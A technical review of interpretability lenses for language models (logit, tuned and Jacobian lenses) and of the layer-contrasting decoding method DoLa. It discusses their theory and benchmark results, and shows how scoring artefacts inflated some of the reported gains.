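The comparison in the paper's appendix used six sets of prompts, including multi-step questions, arithmetic, rhyming poetry, typing errors and text in several languages. Each prompt requires the model to work out a concept that is neither in the input nor the predicted output. The researchers chose one token position in advance and checked how high each lens ranked that concept at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the multi-step and word-association prompts and substantial on the other four.

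The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. In those two sets the reading position is a full stop or a line break, where the next token gives little hint of the hidden concept. However, the tuned lens matched the model's next-token distribution best at every depth. The J-lens matched it worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the plain logit lens through most of the network.

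The J-lens's inventors designed the first test, and it excludes the token that the tuned lens learns to rank first, so it doesn't show that the tuned lens is worse at its own purpose. The interventions are stronger evidence. On multi-step prompts, removing the J-lens direction for a hidden concept changed the model's output about twice as much, by KL divergence, as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Swapping one concept for another along J-lens directions also changed the answer to match the new concept substantially more often, in models of three sizes.

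What each lens shows depends heavily on depth. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 the pattern was roughly this:

| Depth in the network | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Noise | No meaningful reading | Noise |
| 38–58% | Mostly noise | The eventual output | Intermediate concepts |
| 62–92% | Increasingly, intermediate concepts | The eventual output | Intermediate concepts |
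| Last few layers | Next token | Next token | Next token |

On the Mars prompt, for example, the J-lens output changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The logit lens also produced "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58% depth. The J-lens therefore adds the most in a band of about a fifth of the network. Gurnee and colleagues call the logit lens very useful in practice and say it captures much of the same content where it works.

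The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, whose many authors include one of the tuned lens's creators, accepts this ranking. It also describes usefulness for interventions as "largely absent" from the two older lenses. That is too strong, because edits along the older lenses' directions also worked in the same experiments, though less often. The survey relies on Gurnee and colleagues' results, so its agreement is an expert reading of the evidence, not a second test.

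### What a J-lens score means

J-lens scores add up to 1 because of the softmax, but they are not probabilities of the next token. The matrix averages effects over the current position and all later ones, across many unrelated texts. A high score for a word therefore means that states like this one tend to make the model more likely to output that word at some point, if the context calls for it.

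One experiment illustrates the difference. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." In the middle of "crookedly", "orange" was the top J-lens token over a range of layers, although the next token was "edly" and the model had no reason to write "orange" anywhere in its answer. When they instead told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, the readings went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven". In both cases, the reading switched to "edly" in the last few layers.

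The entropy of a J-lens distribution therefore doesn't measure how unsure the model is about its next word. The distribution can't be checked for calibration in the usual way either, because a 60% score for "orange" isn't meant to predict any single event. A graph of J-lens entropy by layer would be especially misleading, because it would describe a list of concepts in the middle layers and something close to the next-token distribution in the last few.

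A word can also appear in the list without the model claiming anything about it. In two of the three kinds of task tested, mentioning a concept in the prompt was enough to put it at the top of the readings on most trials. Telling the model not to think about the concept had about the same effect. If "luck" appears while a model answers the mirror question, the model may accept the superstition, reject it or just have read the word.

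A word's absence from the top J-lens tokens is just as ambiguous. In one pair of prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the same passage twice, once to predict the next word and once to say when the events took place. It correctly continued the passage in the past tense, so it must have represented the tense, but "past" appeared among the top J-lens tokens only when it was asked about the timing. Gurnee and colleagues also approximated each hidden state by a combination of up to about 25 J-lens directions and found that this part never accounted for more than 10% of the states' variance. This part still strongly affects what the model reports. When they tried to change which item the model said it was thinking of, editing this part of a concept's representation put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for equally large edits to the rest. But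 the rest makes up most of the state, and the model can use it without the lens showing anything.

Like the logit lens, the J-lens also reads out only single tokens. A transcript about blackmail gave "black" and "ext", and a question that depends on photosynthesis gave "phot". Gurnee and colleagues propose a "template lens" for such cases. Claude writes passages that lead up to a given word, and the average hidden state at the end of those passages, after statistical adjustment, becomes the direction for that word. With a vocabulary of about 12,700 common words, the template lens decoded "blackmail" as a whole word. But it requires choosing a vocabulary in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer.

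### Why an average Jacobian should work at all

A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes around one particular state. The J-lens averages thousands of Jacobians and multiplies the average by an entire hidden state, which is not a small change. Two mathematical papers from 2026 propose conflicting explanations for why this gives sensible words.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the J-lens as an approximation to the best linear prediction of *y* from the hidden state *h*. Here *y* is the average of the final states at the current and later positions. The prediction W*h* + b with the smallest average squared error has W = Cov(*y*, *h*) Cov(*h*)⁻¹. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution (the multidimensional bell curve), Stein's lemma implies that the average Jacobian equals exactly this W.

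A one-number example shows why the distribution matters. Suppose that the later layers turn *h* into *h*³, which has a slope of 3*h*². If *h* follows a standard bell curve, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting straight line are both 3. If *h* is always close to either 1 or −1, the average slope is still about 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of about 1.

If Yan and colleagues are right, the J-lens is more like the tuned lens than its causal derivation suggests. Both would be linear forecasts, with the tuned lens predicting the next-token distribution and the J-lens predicting an average of present and future final states.

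Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that hidden states are far from Gaussian because of their outlier entries. Yan and colleagues allow for this by deriving the exact gap between the average Jacobian and the best linear map. On the open model Qwen3-8B, they found that both this gap and the error from curvature shrink towards the output. (Their formula for the total error adds the squares of the two, which is correct only if the entries of the hidden state are uncorrelated and have unit variance.) The least-squares account is therefore less secure in the middle layers, where the J-lens has most to add, than near the output, where the J-lens and the logit lens agree anyway.

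Ostrow and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on what survives averaging. Take a direction *v* in the hidden state. The strength with which the average Jacobian passes it on is a product of three factors:

‖Jv‖ = magnitude × coherence across positions × coherence across contexts

Magnitude is the average size of the response to a change along *v*. The two coherence factors range from 0 to 1 and measure how consistently the responses point in the same direction across later positions and across texts. A direction that moves a final state by +10 in half of all texts and by −10 in the other half has an average effect of zero, while one that always moves it by +2 has an average effect of +2.

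This would explain why "orange" appears during the copying task, since the instruction to think of citrus fruits stays relevant at every position. It also fits the finding that the J-lens directions cover a small share of the variance, because none of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along a direction.

The direct tests, however, used an idealised predictor and two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences. In those tests, the theory mostly predicted the order in which the lens ranks hidden variables. In four open language models, Ostrow and colleagues showed only that the average Jacobian looks quite different from the individual ones. Their formula also starts at the next position, so it leaves out the current one, where Yan and colleagues found much of the sensitivity.

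### A reproduction on an open model

Anthropic released the J-lens code, and the website Neuronpedia hosts J-lens readings for open models, so other groups can check the method without access to Claude. Yan and colleagues built their own J-lens for Qwen3-8B from 200 Wikipedia excerpts and ran it on the same six kinds of prompt. They counted the combinations of layer and token position at which the expected concept was among the top ten tokens. The table gives the averages over the six kinds of prompt.

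| Jacobians included in the average | Combinations showing the concept |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| The strongest 20% | 22.1 |
| The strongest 1% | 16.5 |
| Only effects on the same position | 17.1 |
| Only effects on later positions | 15.0 |

The J-lens therefore finds intermediate concepts in a model from another developer. But Yan and colleagues didn't compare it with the logit lens or the tuned lens, so they haven't confirmed that it outperforms either. They describe the work as unfinished and give no error margins for these averages.

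The last two rows of the table show that effects on the same position alone recover most of the concepts, so effects on later tokens contribute less than the definition of the lens suggests. Averaging over texts may matter more. Even a J-lens restricted to the same position would not give the model's next-token confidence, because its matrix describes the effect a state tends to have across many texts, not its effect in the text at hand.

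That averaging could make doubt harder to detect. If Ostrow and colleagues are right, a signal that makes a model hedge in one conversation and ask for details in another would partly cancel out. This could affect U-Space, a method that uses the averaged Jacobian to study uncertainty.

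## DoLa: choosing words by what changes between layers

DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, uses the logit lens to pick the next word. Chuang and colleagues hypothesize that a language model adds much of its factual knowledge in its later layers. If so, a token whose probability rises late deserves more weight than one that was probable all along. In their example, the model has to name the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" keeps a similar probability throughout the network, presumably because a well-known city fits the sentence, while "Olympia", the right answer, gains probability in the higher layers. DoLa therefore compares how much each token's probability has grown, rather than comparing only the final probabilities as ordinary decoding does.

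### Names settle late and function words early

The hypothesis came from watching LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2023. Chuang and colleagues asked it who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and in which year. For each word of the answer, they decoded every second layer and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) from the final distribution. For "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", the divergence stayed very high into the last few layers. For function words such as "was" and "the", and for phrases copied from the question, it was already small from the middle layers onwards. (The copied word "plasma" in nostalgebraist's GPT-2 example settled late instead. Each observation rests on a single passage, so copying may have no typical depth.)

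They then counted which layer differed most from the final output, using 3,250 examples from a dataset that marks the names of people, places and organisations. For tokens in names, it was one of layers 20 to 30 in 59% of cases and layer 0, the word embedding, in 36%. For all other tokens, the figures were 22% and 76%. The text was human-written, so the model may sometimes have expected a name where none came, which adds noise.

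A high divergence could also be an artefact, because the plain logit lens is inaccurate at layers whose coordinates differ from those of the output. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, repeated this kind of measurement with the tuned lens on four models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Function words and punctuation again rose to the top ranks earlier than nouns, verbs and adjectives. When the models correctly recalled a fact of several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token needed the most layers and the rest appeared in much earlier layers. The pattern is therefore probably real, but it applies mainly to the first token of a name.

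It is less clear that the late layers supply the fact. Chuang and colleagues cite a study that located "knowledge neurons" in the topmost layers of BERT, an older language model. Gupta and colleagues, drawing on other work, place stored facts in the middle feed-forward layers. If they are right, a late rise in a word's probability may occur when the model selects something it retrieved earlier. DoLa could work in either case, as long as the right answer gains more than the wrong ones. But wrong names may also become more probable in the late layers, so a late rise doesn't show that a name is correct.

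### The same idea with two models

DoLa takes its scoring rule from *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which compared a large "expert" model with a small "amateur" from the same family, such as OPT-13B with OPT-125M. The goal was to avoid text that repeats itself or drifts off topic. Small models are more prone to both faults, so each token is scored by the expert's log-probability minus the amateur's. In the paper's example, the expert's most likely tokens, "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", would make the text repetitive. The correct continuation, "1961", has a probability of only 0.1 under the expert but gets the highest score after the subtraction.

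Ranking tokens by the difference alone can favor bad ones. The fragment "NetMessage" made no sense in that sentence, and the expert gave it a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹. But the amateur gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, so it had the highest contrast of any token. Obvious tokens can also score too low. After "unic", both models give about 99% to the ending "orn", so its contrast is close to zero and worse endings score higher.

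Li and colleagues solved both problems with a threshold. They kept a token as a candidate only if the expert gave it at least a fraction α of the top token's probability, with α set to 0.1. This removes "NetMessage", and after "unic" it may leave the correct ending as the only candidate. In tests on news, Wikipedia and stories, human evaluators preferred the coherence of the resulting text 2.6 times as often as that of text from nucleus sampling, a standard way to draw from the more probable tokens. Li and colleagues aimed to improve fluency and coherence, not factual accuracy.

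### The algorithm

DoLa replaces the amateur with an earlier layer of the same model. For each new token, the program does the following:

1. Run the model once and keep the hidden states of a set of candidate layers.
2. Apply the unembedding matrix and softmax to each of them to get a distribution over the vocabulary.
3. Measure the JSD between each of these distributions and the final one. The candidate with the largest JSD becomes the premature layer. The final layer is the mature layer.
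4. Discard every token with a final probability below 0.1 times that of the top token.
5. Score each remaining token by log(final probability / premature probability).
6. Apply softmax to the scores, then pick the top token or sample one.

DoLa chooses the layer with the largest JSD because the model must have changed its prediction considerably after that layer, so it is more likely to have added facts there. Step 3 always selects a layer, however small the divergences are, so DoLa applies the contrast to function words as well as names. The threshold in step 4 is the safeguard for easy words.

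Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for running language models, hosts a public version of DoLa that differs slightly from the definitions above. It decodes the intermediate states without the final normalisation that the logit lens normally includes (the DoLa paper's formula doesn't show one either). It also computes the two KL divergences in the wrong direction, from the average to each layer's distribution, so it doesn't maximise exactly the JSD and could select a different layer.

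Without normalisation, an early hidden state with small entries gives nearly equal logits, and so a nearly flat distribution. Dividing by a flat distribution doesn't change the tokens' relative probabilities, so DoLa would then return the model's ordinary probabilities, rescaled over the tokens that pass the threshold. When DoLa chooses a very early layer, it may therefore sometimes apply effectively no contrast. Li and colleagues note the same special case for an amateur model that rates all tokens equally.

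### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. Suppose the model is about to name the capital of Washington State, and all other tokens are too improbable to pass the threshold.

| Token | Premature | Final | Final / premature | Log of ratio | DoLa | Without threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 | −0.18 | 17% | 3% |
| Olympia | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 1.39 | 83% | 16% |
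| Tacoma | 0.001 | 0.02 | 20 | 3.00 | 0% | 81% |

Greedy decoding would pick "Seattle". DoLa's threshold is 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05, which removes "Tacoma". Softmax reverses the logarithm, so each remaining token's probability is its ratio divided by the sum of the remaining ratios. For "Olympia", this is 4 / 4.83. The last column compares all three cities without the threshold. "Tacoma" would rank first because its probability grew twentyfold, although that probability is still very low.

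The threshold can still let errors through. A token whose probability rose from 0.001 to 0.05 would just pass, and its ratio of 50 would easily beat that of "Olympia". The 83% also doesn't measure the model's confidence, because once tokens pass the threshold, it depends only on how much their probabilities grew between layers.

### Which layers to compare

Chuang and colleagues divided the layers into two to four ranges, which they call buckets, and let the program choose only among the even-numbered layers in one bucket. LLaMA-7B has two buckets, layers 0 to 15 and 16 to 31, while the 80-layer LLaMA-65B has four buckets of 20. The researchers used labelled examples to select the bucket. For TruthfulQA and FACTOR, they split the data in two and used each part to select the bucket for the other.

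The highest bucket consistently worked best on TruthfulQA, and the lowest on FACTOR. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to answer length. TruthfulQA's answers are short and depend on a few key words, which suits a contrast with late layers, whereas FACTOR's long sentences contain many words that need no correction. The lowest bucket was also best on the mathematics test GSM8K. Hugging Face's version therefore has a "high" setting for short answers and a "low" setting for longer reasoning. DoLa needs no training, but the user has to know the type of task to choose the right bucket.

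### The repetition penalty

DoLa sometimes repeats earlier sentences, particularly in long chains of reasoning. To reduce this, Chuang and colleagues apply a repetition penalty of 1.2 when the model generates text. The usual implementation divides the score of every token already in the text by 1.2 if the score is positive and multiplies it by 1.2 if it is negative. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and on GSM8K, the penalty improved DoLa but made ordinary decoding worse.

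The scale of the scores may explain the difference. The penalty lowers an ordinary logit of 12 to 10, which divides the token's odds by about 7. Hugging Face's version applies the penalty to the contrasted scores, which are smaller. It would lower the score for "Olympia" from 1.39 to 1.16, which divides its odds by only 1.26.

It therefore matters whether the baseline, ordinary decoding, had the penalty in the main comparison. The paper gives 1.2 as a general setting but doesn't specify the baseline's value. The commands that Chuang lists in *Code for the paper "DoLa"* set no penalty for either method, so the scripts' defaults apply. If the baseline had the penalty, the reported gains on StrategyQA and GSM8K are too high. The penalty doesn't affect the multiple-choice scores, because they involve no generated text.

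### Results on the first LLaMA models

In 2023, Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They compared it with contrastive decoding, using LLaMA-7B as the amateur model. For the 7B model, they also cite results for inference-time intervention (ITI), which uses a trained classifier to shift hidden states.

The table gives the results for TruthfulQA's written answers, which a fine-tuned GPT-3 marked. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out the "I have no comment" replies, assuming the marker counted all of them as truthful.

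| Model and method | Truthful | Truthful and informative | "No comment" | Truthful share of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary | 30.4% | 26.9% | 2.9% | 28% |
| 7B, DoLa | 42.1% | 40.8% | 0.6% | 42% |
| 13B, ordinary | 38.8% | 32.4% | 6.7% | 34% |
| 13B, contrastive decoding | 55.3% | 44.4% | 20.3% | 44% |
| 13B, DoLa | 48.8% | 44.6% | 2.1% | 48% |
| 33B, ordinary | 62.5% | 31.7% | 38.1% | 39% |
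| 33B, contrastive decoding | 81.5% | 36.7% | 62.7% | 50% |
| 33B, DoLa | 56.4% | 49.1% | 8.2% | 53% |
| 65B, ordinary | 50.2% | 34.8% | 19.1% | 38% |
| 65B, contrastive decoding | 75.0% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 55% |
| 65B, DoLa | 54.3% | 49.2% | 4.8% | 52% |

DoLa raised the share of truthful and informative answers by 12 to 17 points. ITI reached 43.5% on the 7B model, slightly more than DoLa, but its classifier needs labelled answers from TruthfulQA.

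At 33B, DoLa's answers were less truthful overall than ordinary ones, and the combined score rose because the model declined to answer much less often. With ordinary decoding, it answered a question about the effects of red shoes with "I have no comment". With DoLa, it answered that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the marker judged false. But the last column rises by 13 or 14 points at every size, so DoLa did more than make the models answer more often. The comparison is rough, since the two methods answered different sets of questions. In one of DoLa's better cases, ordinary decoding gave 4 July 1776 for the official signing of the Declaration of Independence, and DoLa gave the correct date, 2 August.

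When contrastive decoding gave an answer, the answer was truthful about as often, but it declined to answer far more often. Chuang and colleagues suspect this is because the prompt mentions "I have no comment" as a possible reply, and the larger models follow instructions better than the 7B amateur. If so, the contrast amplified instruction-following. Comparing layers carries a similar risk, because later layers may add things other than facts.

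The multiple-choice gains on TruthfulQA look larger but are harder to interpret. On LLaMA-7B, the MC2 score rose from 40.6 to 63.8. Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax for this test alone, because the scores were better without it. With the softmax, MC2 was 52.2, so half of the gain came from leaving it out. MC1 rose by 6.6 points at 7B, changed by less than a point at 13B and 65B, and fell by 1.2 at 33B.

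The threshold also works differently in multiple-choice scoring. The program must score every token in a reference answer, so it gives each token the threshold would exclude a score of −1000. The log ratios of the other tokens are usually only a few units, so an answer with one excluded token almost always scores higher than an answer with two. The number of excluded tokens depends only on the final layer, so part of the multiple-choice gain may not come from contrasting layers. Later researchers corrected DoLa's metrics.

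On the other benchmarks the gains were smaller:

| Model | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 58.3 → 62.0 | 58.6 → 62.2 | 60.1 → 64.1 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| 13B | 61.1 → 62.5 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| 33B | 63.8 → 65.4 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| 65B | 63.6 → 66.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 | 70.5 → 72.9 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

Contrastive decoding beat DoLa on the Wikipedia part of FACTOR at 33B, scoring 71.3. It lowered the GSM8K score at every model size, including by 7 points at 65B. One likely reason is that the 7B amateur model can already reason to some degree, so subtracting its predictions removes something useful. Using a 1.3B amateur instead improved the GSM8K results, but they were still worse than DoLa's.

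Chuang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare answers to 80 open-ended questions, and it generally rated DoLa's higher. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy. GPT-4 gave one DoLa answer 8 out of 10 and described it as accurate, even though the answer put the number of atoms in a grain of salt at 7 × 10²⁵, which would weigh over 3 kilograms, and gave each unit of sodium chloride two sodium atoms instead of one.

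DoLa took only 1% to 8% longer per token than ordinary decoding, because the model runs just once and the extra work is decoding a few more hidden states.

### Does it matter which layer DoLa picks?

To test the selection rule, Chuang and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of layer and ran FACTOR again. The three larger models did worse with random layers than with ordinary decoding. The 13B model, for example, scored 53.8 on the news part with random layers, 61.1 with ordinary decoding and 62.5 with DoLa. The 7B model, however, did slightly better with random layers than with ordinary decoding on both parts of the benchmark.

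Using one fixed layer often worked better than choosing a new one for each token. A fixed layer selected on validation data beat DoLa on most TruthfulQA and FACTOR scores, but DoLa did better on StrategyQA at every model size and on GSM8K at every size except 13B. The best fixed layer can also vary with the data. It was layer 10 for one random sample of GSM8K problems and layer 2 for another. Choosing by JSD mainly reduces tuning, since it takes two to four trial runs, while testing every layer takes 16 to 40.

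The best fixed layer for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA was layer 30, only two before the end. That fits poorly with the idea that DoLa recovers facts the model adds over many later layers. Curth and colleagues suggest that the last few layers may also adjust calibration, and contrasting with layer 30 would exaggerate that adjustment along with any factual correction.

DoLa lowered the FACTOR news score of GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million parameters, from 41.0% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that small models know too few facts for their layers to differ usefully, but that would explain a lack of improvement better than a score below chance. Another possible cause is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so decoding layer 0 mostly returns the input token. The researchers excluded layer 0 for this reason on MPT-7B but don't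 mention doing so for GPT-2.

MPT-7B is the only model outside the LLaMA family for which the DoLa paper reports an improvement, with truthful and informative answers rising from 26.6% to 46.0%. In *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues found that DoLa works poorly in languages other than English. They attribute this to early layers decoding into a different language from the final layer.

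### Errors that the model has learned

Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct misinformation from the training data, because it uses only what the model has already learned. But a model may have learned both a popular misconception and its correction, and then DoLa can help if the correction gains more probability than the misconception in the later layers. This may explain why DoLa does well on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions.

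However, the formula does not favour true answers. If we swap the two cities in the worked example, the probability of "Olympia" falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and that of "Seattle" rises from 0.10 to 0.40. Ordinary decoding then gives the right answer, "Olympia", but DoLa gives "Seattle" a probability of 83%.

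## Tests of layer contrasting on other models, and later versions

Nearly all the early evidence for DoLa came from the first LLaMA models. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models from seven families and found a clear benefit on only two, the original LLaMA-7B and Pythia 6.9B, both from 2023.

They used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and the news part of FACTOR, with six worked examples before each question. For each model, they tried four ranges of candidate layers at DoLa's usual threshold, α = 0.1, then kept the best range and tried six thresholds from 0 to 0.9. The table shows the best result for each model, chosen by MC1 on TruthfulQA and by accuracy on FACTOR. Because they chose the settings on the same questions used for the reported results, the comparison is biased in DoLa's favour.

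| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
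| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

The drop in MC2 to 46 overstates how much DoLa hurts Qwen 2 72B. That score comes from a threshold of 0.5, which gave the best MC1. At 0.1, MC2 was 60, but no setting matched ordinary decoding on any of the three TruthfulQA scores. For Qwen 2 7B and the two 70B models, the paper gives two different baselines, and DoLa gains less than two points even over the ones more favourable to it.

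### The scoring error

Leaving out the final softmax, which accounted for half of the original MC2 gain on LLaMA-7B, favours longer answers. The score of a multiple-choice answer should be the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are never positive, so an extra token cannot raise the total. Da Silva and colleagues found that DoLa's raw contrast scores were positive, so every extra token raised an answer's total.

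Suppose a false answer has three tokens whose log-probabilities add up to −3, and a true answer has eight tokens whose log-probabilities add up to −10. The false answer has the higher total. If 10 is added to each token's log-probability, the totals become 27 and 70, and the true answer now has the higher total because it is longer.

Da Silva and colleagues removed the layer contrast to show that length alone could produce such gains. They shifted the final layer's logits so that the smallest was zero, added 20 to each, and summed them without a softmax. LLaMA-7B's MC2 rose to 61.5, almost the same as the 61.8 they got from DoLa without softmax. The trick raised MC2 on all ten models, for example from 49 to 65 on Llama 3 8B, although it added no information about any fact. This is another way surface features of TruthfulQA's answers can inflate a score.

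DoLa does still help LLaMA-7B when the scoring is correct, and the improvement on FACTOR is as large as in the original paper.

### Why the contrast often changes nothing

Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. In most models, both stayed low and then began to rise at the same layer. They conclude that an early layer offers little to contrast with, since neither answer's probability has started to rise there.

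The graphs alone don't establish this. DoLa divides by the early layer's probability, so the difference between two values that both look like zero on a graph can still matter. If one token has an early probability of 0.0001 and another has 0.000001, the contrast favours the second by a factor of 100. The contrast is uninformative only if the early layer gives the candidates roughly equal probabilities.

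The formula shows why such a flat distribution has no effect. Let q(final) and q(early) be the two distributions, and let K be the set of tokens that pass the threshold. DoLa gives a token *x* in K the probability:

DoLa(x) = [q(final, x) / q(early, x)] / Σ [q(final, y) / q(early, y)], summed over y in K

If q(early) equals the same constant *c* for every token in K, then *c* cancels:

DoLa(x) = q(final, x) / Σ q(final, y), summed over y in K

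With α = 0, K is the whole vocabulary and nothing changes. With a higher threshold, greedy decoding still picks the same token. More generally, if the early probabilities of two tokens differ by a factor of *r*, DoLa changes their odds by that factor. In the Washington State example, "Olympia" overtook "Seattle" only because the early layer gave "Seattle" six times the probability of "Olympia".

The same algebra explains the length bias. Without softmax, the contrast score is log q(final, x) − log *c*, the ordinary log-probability plus a fixed bonus for each token. For a flat distribution over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, *c* is 1/32,000 and the bonus is about 10.4. A flat early layer therefore strongly favours long answers when the softmax is missing, although it has no effect under correct scoring.

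The next-token distribution from an early layer can be almost uniform. In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the layer that DoLa selects in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 trivia questions. The average entropy of its distribution, converted to bits, was 16.95, close to the maximum of 16.97 for the model's vocabulary. The final layer's average was 1.98 bits. On average, the two layers' top 25 tokens had fewer than one token in common.

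DoLa's layer selection contributes to this. On TruthfulQA, Yu and colleagues found that it consistently chose the lowest available layer, which was layer 16 when the candidates came from the upper half of the network and layer 0 when they came from the lower half. A nearly flat distribution overlaps little with a peaked final prediction, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is close to the maximum. DoLa's selection rule, which is intended to find the most useful layer, can therefore select one that contains almost no prediction.

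A flat early layer could also explain why the scores of Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo did not change. These models scored best on TruthfulQA with a threshold of 0, at which contrasting with a flat early layer leaves every probability unchanged. At the usual threshold of 0.1, their MC1 scores were 0.7 to 2.8 points below ordinary decoding, presumably because the threshold excludes words in some reference answers.

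How flat the early layers' predictions look may depend on the software. For text generation, Yu and colleagues used the Hugging Face version of DoLa, which skips the final normalisation when it decodes early layers. With normalisation, the same layers might give confident predictions, though not necessarily useful ones. Da Silva and colleagues also found an exception in Gemma 2 9B, where the logit lens gives the top token a probability of nearly 1 in early layers, but they didn't test DoLa on that model.

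It is unclear why the first LLaMA model differs from later ones. Da Silva and colleagues suspected that the cause was a second stage of training, on higher-quality text, that many recent models go through. They checked this on OLMo, whose developers publish intermediate versions, and found the late, simultaneous rise after only 100 billion tokens of training, long before the second stage. Differences in architecture, such as number of layers or vocabulary size, didn't explain the pattern either.

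### When an earlier layer is more accurate

DoLa also relies on later layers moving the prediction towards the truth. This can fail when the prompt contains wrong worked examples. With such prompts, which Belrose and colleagues took from a 2023 experiment by Halawi and colleagues, an intermediate layer was often more accurate than the final output. If the right answer loses probability after that layer, contrasting it with the final layer favours a wrong answer.

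Late layers can do harm even when the prompt isn't misleading. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models usually answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

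Datta and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the count from the hidden state at the end of the word, and tested them on words not in the training data. The probes were over 80% accurate at most layers, and they could recover the count even when the model answered wrongly. They were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information was lost between the two positions.

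The logit lens showed the default answer rising relative to the correct one near the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward sublayer of the second-to-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, and the last layer's attention and feed-forward sublayers added about 9 and 8. Models with up to 9 billion parameters and versions trained to follow instructions behaved similarly. Contrasting an early layer with the last one would probably make this error worse, because it would raise the score of "1", which rises late, but Datta and colleagues didn't test DoLa.

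They describe the late layers as suppressing the correct answer, but the logit-lens evidence for this is weak. They measured the gap between the wrong and correct answers on about 100 questions that the model answered wrongly. If an early reading gives both answers almost no probability, the gap must widen by the end on every such question, even if nothing pushes the correct answer down. The probe results don't show suppression either, since a count can be recoverable from a hidden state without any layer predicting it as the next token. Activation patching gives some independent support, because it identified a late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B that worked against the correct answer.

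Errors that a model makes with high confidence are also hard to remove by contrasting layers. In tests by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), reported in *The Alignment Paradox*, DoLa and four other fixes applied while the model answers eliminated at most about 8% of these errors.

### Choosing the layer by attention

Later versions of DoLa try to get a more useful signal from the same network. The smallest change is to choose the early layer differently. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) kept the rest of DoLa the same but chose this layer using the attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes at the current position. They averaged the weights over each layer's attention heads and tried three rules: choosing the layer whose weights differ most from the final layer's,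 the one with the most spread-out weights, or the one with the most concentrated weights.

On LLaMA-7B, the rule that favours concentrated attention raised MC2 from DoLa's 56.5 to 62.8. On Mistral 7B v0.1, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, all the new rules were within about half a point of DoLa on every TruthfulQA score. On these three models, DoLa and all the new rules beat ordinary decoding by 8 to 12 points on MC2.

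Those gains are probably a scoring artefact. Sakai and colleagues followed DoLa's original evaluation protocol. Their ordinary MC2 for Mistral, 48.0, is almost identical to the 48.1 of Da Silva and colleagues, who found no gain from DoLa on the same model with correct scoring. Flat early layers would also explain why the choice of rule makes so little difference, because if all the candidate layers are flat, each one adds the same bonus per token.

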